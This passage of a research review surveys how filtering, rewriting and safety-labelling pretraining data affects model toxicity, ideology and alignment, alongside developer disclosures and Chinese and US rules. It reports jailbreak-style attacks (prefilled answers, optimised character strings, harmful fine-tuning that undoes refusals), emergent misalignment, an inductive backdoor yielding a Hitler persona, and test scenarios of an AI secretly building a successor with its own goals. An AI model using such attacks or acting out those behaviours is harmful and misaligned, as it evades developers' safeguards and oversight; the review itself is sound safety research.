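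Rewriting can also lose information. One page in the original corpus was a museum-style entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It recorded that the victims were Black and that people bought such postcards as souvenirs. The rewritten version begins with a child asking a parent about a picture, and the parent explaining that some people were hurtful because of racism and a lack of understanding. That opening leaves out the city, the year and the trade in souvenirs. The original described history without promoting hatred, but the classifier treated it as harmful and the rewriter made it vaguer.

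Trhlik and colleagues found less benefit from rewriting in their much smaller experiment. Using a language model to rewrite toxic sentences instead of deleting them slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest the rewriting may have introduced the language model's own style and biases into the corpus. Both results could be right, since Trhlik's team measured stereotypes and Maini's team measured refusals.

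### When to begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model benefits from receiving its training material in a particular order. They used the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons from Maini's project, and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One setting included the new material from the start. Two others used only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and the last used only safe text throughout.

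Under ordinary text generation, the base models that got the material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the model that never got it was the least safe. After further training on mathematics problems, starting at 20% gave the best results. With the search procedure that avoids the warning marker, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

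Probes could separate safe from harmful text most cleanly in the models that saw the material from the start, yet those models weren't the safest under ordinary generation. A clear internal representation of harm may therefore help mainly when something, such as the search procedure, uses it.

The safe-only model also answered fewer questions correctly on the trivia test TriviaQA, scoring 6.0% compared with 12.7% for the model that got the rewritten material throughout. Average performance across seven tests differed by only about one point, so the loss was mostly in factual recall.

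Starting earlier also means training on more of the new material, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't rise steadily with quantity, so timing must matter too. That is reasonable, but too much of the material could also do harm by itself, which would explain the same result. They would need to give every model the same amount and vary only when they introduced it.

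Adding a small amount of safety text near the end of pretraining can also help. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared ordinary web text with a safety corpus in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, followed by identical post-training. Refusals later eroded less with the safety corpus, by a measure that fell from 51.2 to 35.7 on one set of unsafe requests and from 11.8 to 7.2 on another. A single pass through the 219-million-token corpus gave most of the benefit. A developer could perhaps leave the main corpus largely unfiltered and add safety text at the end of pretraining.

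### A verdict every hundred words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that deleting or rewriting harmful text is not enough, because a model can assemble harmful answers from harmless text. They demonstrated this using invented drugs and health outcomes. A model was allowed to describe a drug's effects, including side effects, but had to refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm.

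The researchers deleted every training statement that went from a harm to its cause. The model had still read which drugs caused which harms, and it combined this knowledge with an ability, learned from harmless examples, to answer questions in the reverse direction. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the filtered model gave the forbidden information 31% of the time, rising to 43% after harmless further training. Rewriting instead of deleting led to higher rates, 43% and 62%. Deleting every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73% to 54%.

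Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps the text and adds safety labels to it. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one. After a safe segment they inserted the word "Safe", and after an unsafe one they inserted "Unsafe", the type of harm and an end-of-text marker. The model therefore learns to check what it has just written and to stop if it is unsafe. In the artificial world, this reduced the two failure rates to 8% and 2% without lowering accuracy.

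They then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real educational web text. The table shows how often these models complied with harmful requests under two attacks. In the first, the attacker wrote the beginning of the model's answer. In the second, a program optimised a string of characters to add to the request.

| Stage with safety verdicts | Attacker begins the answer | Optimised characters |
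| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Including verdicts in pretraining did not protect the models against these attacks unless post-training used verdicts too. Using them only in post-training gave most of the protection, and adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining failures by more than half. The pretraining verdicts seem to have helped the models recognise harm, because the share of unsafe responses the models identified rose from 80% to 91%.

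After harmless further training, the full method still had a failure rate of zero, but this depended on two measures. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own safety examples into the new training data and changed the conversation format to prompt a verdict. Without these measures, the failure rate was 20.75%. When an attacker trained the model on harmful answers instead, the failure rate was 7% with both measures and 79.5% without them. Both measures require the developer to keep control of the model, so the method is much less useful for a model that anyone can download.

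Their comparison also showed a drawback of Maini's model that the original tests had missed. The model refused to write a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare or help advertise nappies. It scored 13% on an instruction-following test, compared with 28% for the model with safety verdicts. Maini's team had reported no extra refusals on a different set of harmless requests, so the result depends on what people ask.

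Adding verdicts to text, like filtering it, depends on whose definition of unsafe is used. The classifier used for the verdicts correctly labelled 96% of safe responses in a set of benchmarks but only 63% of safe requests. While a politically biased deletion filter leaves gaps in what a model has read, training on a biased classifier's verdicts would teach the model to repeat the classifier's mistakes after every paragraph.

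### Why deletion works better for knowledge

Deletion works well for some kinds of technical knowledge, although the results so far make it look like a poor safeguard. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. It cut 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless, without noticeably reducing the models' general abilities. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of adversarial training, whereas attackers usually need a few hundred at most to undo safeguards added in post-training. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

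Deleting individual words can work even better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked each medical token. In one version, these tokens stayed in the input but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them. The rest of each document stayed in the corpus, so a news report could lose only its sentence about a disease.

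The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

After training on example refusals, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. This is surprising because a model might seem to need knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. The model trained without medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

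Rathi and Radford think the successful model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to refuse a whole subject but not to make distinctions within it, and the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. This approach wouldn't work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless text, so a model trained only on harmless text would still find them familiar.

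O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that deleting training text works for precise facts but not for propensities, which would explain why deletion succeeded in their experiment and failed in Maini's. If a procedure depends on eight choices with ten options each, a model that has never read the answer has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it. But a model needs only a people's name and a word from any page about rats to call them vermin.

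*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reports a result that fits this hypothesis: a method designed to remove knowledge worked poorly on toxicity, which was spread across many layers of the model. But the hypothesis has not been tested directly, because the two experiments behind it used models of different sizes, trained on different text and attacked in different ways. A better experiment would remove a technical subject and a propensity from the same corpus and measure how much further training it took to restore each.

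Deletion does reduce propensities in base models, as experiments by Longpre's and Welbl's teams showed, but there isn't yet evidence that this effect is as durable as the removal of facts. Rathi and Radford guess that their results extend to filtering for a model's character, but they tested only medicine.

### Doctrine and attitude

Fanatical ideology falls on both sides of this line. Part of it is doctrine, which includes founding texts, lists of enemies, invented histories, code words and symbols. A model can't infer that a particular number stands for a slogan, or what a movement's founder claimed about a particular war. The rest is attitude. Absolute certainty, hatred of an out-group and readiness to use any means all appear in novels, family quarrels, war speeches and sports forums.

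If the hypothesis is right, a thorough filter could keep a model from learning a movement's doctrine while barely changing how easily it becomes fanatical. Such a model would be bad at imitating the movement's pamphlets and spotting its code words. Given a few examples of contempt for some group, it might continue them as readily as any other model. Like the drug model, it could also assemble a case for persecution from individually harmless parts, such as crime statistics, loyalty to one's own people and a belief that threats justify force.

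Even the doctrine would be harder to remove than a technical subject. O'Brien's team could delete any page with two suspicious terms because a model can be useful without most specialist biology. Applying the same rule to the vocabulary of Nazism would delete much of the writing about twentieth-century history. A filter that spared the histories would also keep the doctrine they quote. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use removed information when it appeared in a prompt, so a user could supply the doctrine by pasting in a manifesto.

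How much this matters depends on which danger concerns the developer. A developer worried about mass-produced propaganda for an existing movement has some reason to remove the movement's texts, because a propagandist would then have to supply the doctrine. Althaus and his co-authors worry more about an AI system that is itself certain, hateful and ruthless. A system could direct those attitudes at an enemy that no existing text mentions.

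## Controlled experiments: adding or removing particular beliefs

A model can stop swearing without changing the opinions it expresses, so experiments on rude language reveal little about ideology. Several other teams have varied the ideas in the training text while keeping the language mostly civil. Most trained an existing model further instead of pretraining a new one.

### Partisan news and forums

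Ceron and colleagues found that models' political stances correlate with their training data, but they didn't change the data to see what would happen. Feng, Park and colleagues had already run such an experiment on a small scale in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets and Reddit forums. A classifier removed posts that looked hateful. The models then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that gives a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

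Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. The most striking change came from left-wing Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model to either end of the scale.

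The questionnaire is a crude measure, and critics say it has vague statements and a libertarian slant. But the text still had an effect after hate-speech filtering, so developers can't rely on a toxicity filter to keep ideology out.

Feng and colleagues next trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy was almost identical, between 88.3% and 88.8% on one set of examples, but the scores for particular targets of hate speech varied more.

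| Target of the hate speech | Left-wing news | Left-wing Reddit | Right-wing news | Right-wing Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-wing versions were better at detecting hatred of the three minorities. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-wing versions tend to be better at detecting hatred of men and white people. The evidence for men is mixed, because one right-wing version had the highest score and the other the lowest.

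Each side's models were better at detecting political misinformation from the other side. The left-wing models were stricter with right-wing outlets and missed more false claims from CNN and the *New York Times*, while the right-wing models did the opposite.

This result weakens the case for protection by recognition. If reading a movement's own text taught a model to recognise its falsehoods, the right-wing versions should have been good at catching false claims from right-wing outlets. Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to detect white supremacist hatred should train the model further on text from communities that criticise white supremacy. This suggestion fits the view that text about fanaticism is more useful than text by fanatics, although ordinary partisan news is very different from both.

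### State media

Governments can put far more text online than most other groups. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, for Chinese state messaging. They compared its documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, shared long strings of words with one of these articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

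Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of those sites would miss most of the scripted wording, which had spread across the rest of the Chinese web.

To see what such text does to a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave each version the same instruction training in English. Using GPT-4o, they compared the versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training.

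If the added text made no difference, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave it almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also led to more favourable answers, but less often. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the model without extra Chinese text said it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

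The effect was strongest when the question was in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese. English answers changed too, but less.

The 80% figure shows how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much. The articles were also the last text the model was trained on before its instruction training, and recent text tends to influence models most. The same articles scattered through trillions of tokens might have a weaker effect.

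The behaviour of commercial models fits this explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They judged the Chinese answers more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions about other subjects, where the language should make no difference. Patriotic text by ordinary Chinese writers could account for some of the gap.

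*TildeOpen LLM*, which describes removing Russian pages on topics such as war, raises a similar worry that Russian law suppresses one side of the argument and leaves the web one-sided. Waight's results make that worry more credible, but they come from adding text, so they don't show that removing it would make a model balanced. Removal would also discard a sizable share of the text in some small languages. State media make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

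### Stories about AI

The best evidence from full pretraining runs concerns training text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on an unfiltered corpus. For the second, the researchers used word lists to remove most discussion of AI, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. The other two were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

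Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, such as building a successor that shares its developers' goals or one that secretly shares the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to check whether the models applied what they had learned to new situations. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

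| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly helped, as protection by absence predicts for a base model, but adding good examples helped much more. The filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so this isn't a clean test of removing bad examples. In many of the good examples, an AI considers a misaligned action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses differently. The best-behaved model was therefore trained on a great deal of text about misbehaviour, along with the reasons against it.

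All four models then received the same post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on good examples also did substantially better than the filtered model.

The model that had read extra stories of misbehaving AI also did better than the unfiltered model after post-training, although it had been no better beforehand. The researchers suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan experiments, that reading about bad behaviour makes it easier to correct later. They could run each version only once, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

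Developers may not need to retrain a model from scratch to use the method. When the good examples were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Adding good examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### From AI stories to political ideology

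These results apply only partly to politics. The test was about how an AI assistant would act, and the added documents described how AI assistants act. A fascist pamphlet describes people, so a model could learn how fascists talk without predicting that an assistant would talk that way.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on stories about human characters can pass their traits to the assistant, particularly when the characters resemble it. A courteous ideologue who patiently answers questions resembles a chatbot more than a screaming extremist does, and a toxicity filter would probably keep the ideologue's writing.

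It is also uncertain how long a value learned from documents lasts. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) further trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as a normal part of competent decision-making. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. But this advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

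The documents had an advantage in that comparison because they gave the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The effect in *Alignment Pretraining* may have lasted longer because the researchers added roughly a thousand times as much text as Brazilek and Tidmarsh did.

Most people agree that an AI shouldn't deceive its operators, so developers can write good examples without taking sides. That would be harder on political topics such as immigration or abortion. Examples of people weighing evidence and treating opponents fairly, as Althaus and his co-authors propose, would be easier to defend.

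### Harmless facts and a fanatic's persona

A model can take on a fanatic's character without any fanatical text in its fine-tuning data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless biographical facts that matched Adolf Hitler, and the model adopted his persona.

A possible explanation, proposed in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate the many people whose writing it reads. Knowing what sort of person is speaking makes a text easier to predict, so the model learns to infer the speaker from small clues. Under this hypothesis, post-training then builds an assistant from fragments of these speakers.

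A simple calculation shows how harmless clues could add up. Suppose a model starts with some odds that the speaker is Hitler rather than an ordinary person. Each fact multiplies those odds by a ratio *r*, which is how much likelier the fact is if the speaker is Hitler:

odds after *n* facts = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

If the starting odds are one in a million and each of 20 independent facts is twice as likely for Hitler, the odds rise by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. They are now roughly even, although no single fact gave him away. (The numbers are invented, and a model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly.)

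A model trained without any text about Hitler couldn't connect the facts with him. Every ratio would be 1 and the odds wouldn't change, which is an argument for leaving such text out of training. But that model also couldn't recognize that a user's hero resembles Hitler, or warn a developer about the pattern in the training data.

A realistic filter probably wouldn't produce such a model. Hitler's biography is in encyclopaedias, school textbooks and histories of the war. A filter that removed *Mein Kampf* and neo-Nazi forums would keep these sources, so the model could still make the connection.

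The effect also occurs without a famous figure. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics, written in dry academic prose with either a left-wing or a right-wing slant. The models' views also shifted on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model scored their replies to two sets of 85 prompts on a scale from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

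| Fine-tuning text | Prompts about hard-right views | Prompts about hard-left views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-wing economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-wing economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The model trained on left-wing economics produced arguments that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. The right-wing version's answers became more extreme by about the same amount on the hard-left prompts as on the hard-right ones, so some of the change may come from weaker safeguards rather than a new ideology.

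Many of these prompts pushed the model towards an extreme answer. Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions, such as what the model thought of a particular group. The original model never gave an extreme answer, while the version trained on right-wing economics gave one 28% of the time. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary assistant data into the training data roughly halved the left-wing version's overall political shift and reduced the right-wing version's shift by more.

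The economics answers contained nothing about race or revolution, so the model must have drawn on something it had learned earlier. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of a similar effect. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice, which made the models misbehave on unrelated questions as well. They then identified internal features that could cause this misbehaviour and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

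Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably make a model misbehave, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The stories may therefore give a model a villain to imitate, and the question-and-answer format may teach it to answer as that villain. Vetter and colleagues didn't pretrain a model without such stories, so we don't know whether the same fine-tuning would have made it misbehave.

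*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied what a model saw in pretraining, using artificial tasks that each had a good and a bad version. The researchers later trained the model to do one task badly and measured how far the bad behaviour spread to other areas. For the hardest task, the ratio of this spread to the change in the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as they added more bad examples to pretraining. This gives some support to the idea that leaving bad examples out of pretraining limits the later spread of bad behaviour, but nothing in the tasks resembled hatred or political violence.

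*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for traits such as "evil" appear early in pretraining and can still change a model's behaviour after post-training, so a pretraining filter would at least act at the right time. But in one of the two model families tested, most of the early "evil" directions had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

### The missing experiment

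No published experiment appears to have removed extremist text from pretraining and then measured fanatical attitudes. Nikolaev and Mattheis counted such text and called for discussion of whether it is suitable for training, but they didn't train models with and without it. Other teams have removed toxic language, technical knowledge or discussion of AI.

An experiment on fanaticism could follow the design of *Alignment Pretraining*, whose models differed only in the text under study. Researchers would need to define fanaticism before seeing any results, and could use Althaus's three criteria. Experts with different political views could label examples and record whether each writer endorses the ideas or only reports them. The researchers could then train five versions of a model.

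| Version | Text by fanatics | Text about fanaticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full corpus | Kept | Kept |
| Narrow filter | Removed | Kept |
| Broad filter | Removed | Removed |
| Control | Kept, but an equal amount of other political text removed | Kept |
| Enriched | Increased twentyfold | Kept |

The control would show whether a change comes from losing fanatical text or just from losing similar text. The documents removed for the control should match the fanatical ones in length, date, source and anger. Comparing the narrow and broad filters would show whether histories and rebuttals provide the benefits people attribute to exposure to fanatical text.

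The experiment includes an enriched version because the natural amount of fanatical text may be too small to have a measurable effect. If one document in 2,000 is fanatical and of average length, a corpus of 500 billion tokens contains 250 million tokens of fanatical text. *Alignment Pretraining* added 5 billion tokens to a corpus of that size, 20 times as much. If even the enriched version were no more fanatical than the others, removing the original 250 million tokens would be unlikely to help.

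To measure dogmatism, researchers could ask a model how likely a political claim is, show it strong evidence against the claim and ask again. A dogmatic model would barely change its estimate. To measure hatred of an out-group, they could ask the model to divide aid or punishment between people who differ only in their group. For violence, they could describe a movement that can pursue its aims by persuasion or by force, and vary only its ideology.

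Some of the groups should be invented, so that the tests measure attitude as well as doctrine. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) illustrates the difference. The model was trained from scratch on old Classical Chinese texts, which contain no modern fascist writing, yet it reproduces their offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

Each trait needs its own score, because a model that became more certain but less violent might have the same average score as before. People who don't know which model wrote each answer should check a sample of the scores. The researchers should also test whether the models can recognise coded propaganda and explain why a movement attracted followers.

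Researchers would need to run these tests on the base models, after identical post-training, and again after harmless further training such as mathematics problems. They could then fine-tune each model on fanatical text and count how many examples it takes to make each one fanatical. A last test could use harmless biographical facts, as Betley's team did.

If the narrowly filtered model stayed less fanatical than the control at every stage and took longer to corrupt, that would favour protection by absence. If that advantage disappeared after post-training, that would favour protection by recognition. If only the broadly filtered model became worse at spotting propaganda, developers could remove the pamphlets but keep the histories to preserve that ability.

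The main practical problem is chance variation between training runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two versions, researchers need roughly

runs per version = 16σ² / *d*²

where σ is the typical size of that variation. If runs vary by 2 percentage points and the true difference is 3, each version needs about seven runs. Each run for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor used to train AI, so 35 runs would take 700,000 hours. Smaller models would cost much less, but they might be too weak to hold a consistent ideology.

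## Deployed models and official rules: who draws the boundary

Nobody has measured how removing extremist text affects a finished model, so companies and governments choose their filters for other reasons, such as law, reputation and cost. Some publish those reasons.

### From Llama 2 to Beam

In 2023 Meta decided against toxicity filtering for its open model Llama 2. Its researchers explained in *Llama 2* (2023) that a base model trained on hateful text is useful for more tasks, including detecting hate speech, and that heavy filtering can accidentally erase some demographic groups. They also reported that a model trained on such text needs fewer examples to learn safe behaviour in post-training, which is the claim behind protection by recognition. They cited Welbl's and Xu's teams but gave no figures of their own to support this claim.

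Meta's researchers suspected that light filtering was part of the reason Llama 2 did no better than other models on toxicity. On prompts from ToxiGen, 21% of the smallest Llama 2 base model's continuations were toxic, compared with 15% for a Falcon model of the same size, whose developers had used a large blocklist of web addresses. But the models differed in many other ways, and the gap between the largest versions was only about one percentage point.

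The researchers also found little toxicity in the corpus, since a classifier gave only 0.2% of documents a score of 0.5 or more. But they scored each line separately and averaged the results, so a page with 30 viciously hateful lines and 70 harmless ones would score about 0.3 and not count as toxic.

A year later, Meta did filter the training data for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it removed domains ranked as harmful under "a variety of Meta safety standards", along with known adult sites. It also counted obscene words to catch adult sites missing from its lists. In describing this step, Meta doesn't list the domains, give a cutoff or explain the change, so readers can't tell whether an extremist magazine counted as harmful.

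Some developers filter for commercial reasons. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) recommends filtering because a model that produces hateful, abusive or profane language is unsuitable for business use, which is a reason to remove rudeness rather than extremism. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a broader filter, with about 13 million blocked domains, 36,289 blocked words, and classifiers for pornography and toxicity. Its developers chose the blocked words cautiously because word blocking can remove a lot of acceptable text.

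The toxicity filter for the Swiss model Apertus removed the most toxic 5% of documents, but only in nine languages. *Apertus* explains in a footnote that the filter skipped code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages, which the developers considered filtered already. The larger model's English web text came entirely from these two collections during the first 5 trillion and last 3 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens, so the English filter affected only part of the text in between.

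For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used a blocklist of web addresses to filter out spam and adult sites. The steps that the paper *Olmo 3* lists for processing web pages don't include a toxicity classifier like the one used for the first Dolma corpus.

Reflection, the company behind Beam, similarly removed "not safe for work" text and personal data but left detection tailored to individual harms for future models, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. Rules and a quality classifier removed far more, cutting 86% of the English web text left after deduplication.

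Reflection also tested quality classifiers on a small set of hard-to-classify pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, two popular open classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, while Reflection's own scored 0.91. Whether an extremist essay stays in the training data probably depends more on how the quality classifier treats such writing than on a pornography filter.

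### What closed developers disclose

Companies that keep their models' weights private say less about filtering. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes filtering text for quality and safety. It lists methods the company may use to remove illegal content, such as keyword rules, digital fingerprint matching, and classifiers, but gives no thresholds or removal counts. It is more specific about copyright, naming the US government list of piracy sites that OpenAI consulted.

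EU law requires this summary, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its format. The form OpenAI completed has a heading for the removal of illegal content, but only an optional box for other information about data processing. A company can therefore complete the form without mentioning how it treats lawful extremist text.

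Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says that Google filters content case by case, including pornography, violent content and child sexual abuse material. The card doesn't define "violent", so we can't tell how the filtering affects war reporting. In 2024 the Allen Institute's researchers wrote in *Dolma* that they knew "next to nothing" about the pretraining data for Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 adds only that the company's cleaning and filtering methods included "deduplication and classification".

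| Model | Removed as harmful | Tool | Threshold published? | Removed text available? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | Nothing for toxicity | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Llama 3 | Adult and "harmful" sites | Domain lists, word counts | No | No |
| Apertus | Most toxic 5% in nine languages, with exemptions | Classifier for each language | Yes | Yes, by rerunning the released code |
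| Olmo 3 | Adult sites | Domain list | Not applicable | Partly, by refiltering the public crawl |
| Beam | "Not safe for work" text | Unnamed automated filter | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Illegal and "unsafe" content | Keywords, fingerprints and classifiers, as possible methods | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Pornography, violence, child abuse material | Unnamed | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not specified | "Classification" | No | No |

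None of these developers describes a filter specifically for extremist ideology. Some may remove extremist text under a general heading such as "safety", but outsiders cannot check.

### China's limits on training data

Governments can also design filters, and China's criteria are unusually detailed. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, TC260-003, for companies that offer generative AI to the public. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted its main requirements and took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies must register public chatbots, and the authorities expect a safety assessment that broadly follows it.

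The documents list 31 risks. The political ones include:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security or damaging the country's image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred.

This list protects the government as well as the public. A page praising a massacre would count as promoting terrorism, and an accurate report of a massacre by the army could count as damaging the country's image.

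Developers must assess each source before collecting its text and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They then filter the text they collect. Finally, people check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% of these must be free of all 31 risks. Automated tools also check at least a tenth of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must be free of the same risks.

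The human check allows up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. If 5% of a corpus broke the rules, the sample would contain about 200 bad items and have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of passing. At 3%, it would almost always pass. Rare material would barely affect the result, since at the rate Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for Dolma, 4,000 documents would include about two extremist or hateful ones.

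The rule about sources is much harsher. A developer would have to reject an entire foreign newspaper if 6% of its articles broke the rules.

The finished model has to pass tests as well. It must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, including some about China's political system and history. A developer can meet these targets in post-training even if the corpus filter missed a lot. Waight's team showed that adding state-scripted articles changes a model's answers, but they didn't test the effects of China's deletion rules.

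### The US order on "woke" AI

The US government tries to influence models through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma to avoid and includes no right-wing equivalent.

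The order sets no rules for training data. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 relies on contracts and disclosure. Vendors must supply documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report output that breaks the principles. Agencies that want more detail can ask vendors about pretraining and post-training. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, so new federal contracts for language models should now include the principles. The principles apply only to companies that sell to the government.

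The word "intentionally" limits how far the order applies to pretraining. Every corpus that Ceron's team examined contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. A developer who deletes left-leaning pages to balance such a corpus has arguably encoded a judgement intentionally, but it isn't obvious that one who trains on the corpus unchanged has. On this reading, the order discourages political filtering, though a company that fears losing a contract might still filter quietly or change the model's answers in post-training.

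### Grok's instructions and Grok's corpus

In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. The plan was far more ambitious than any filter described so far. Musk also asked users of X, his social network, to contribute "divisive facts" for training.

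The plan's effect on Grok is hard to establish. Grok 4 came out on 9 July, less than three weeks later, which left little time to rewrite a corpus and train on it. In October xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by Grok and the most visible product of the idea. At neither launch did xAI publish a training corpus or a comparison of models trained on the original and rewritten text.

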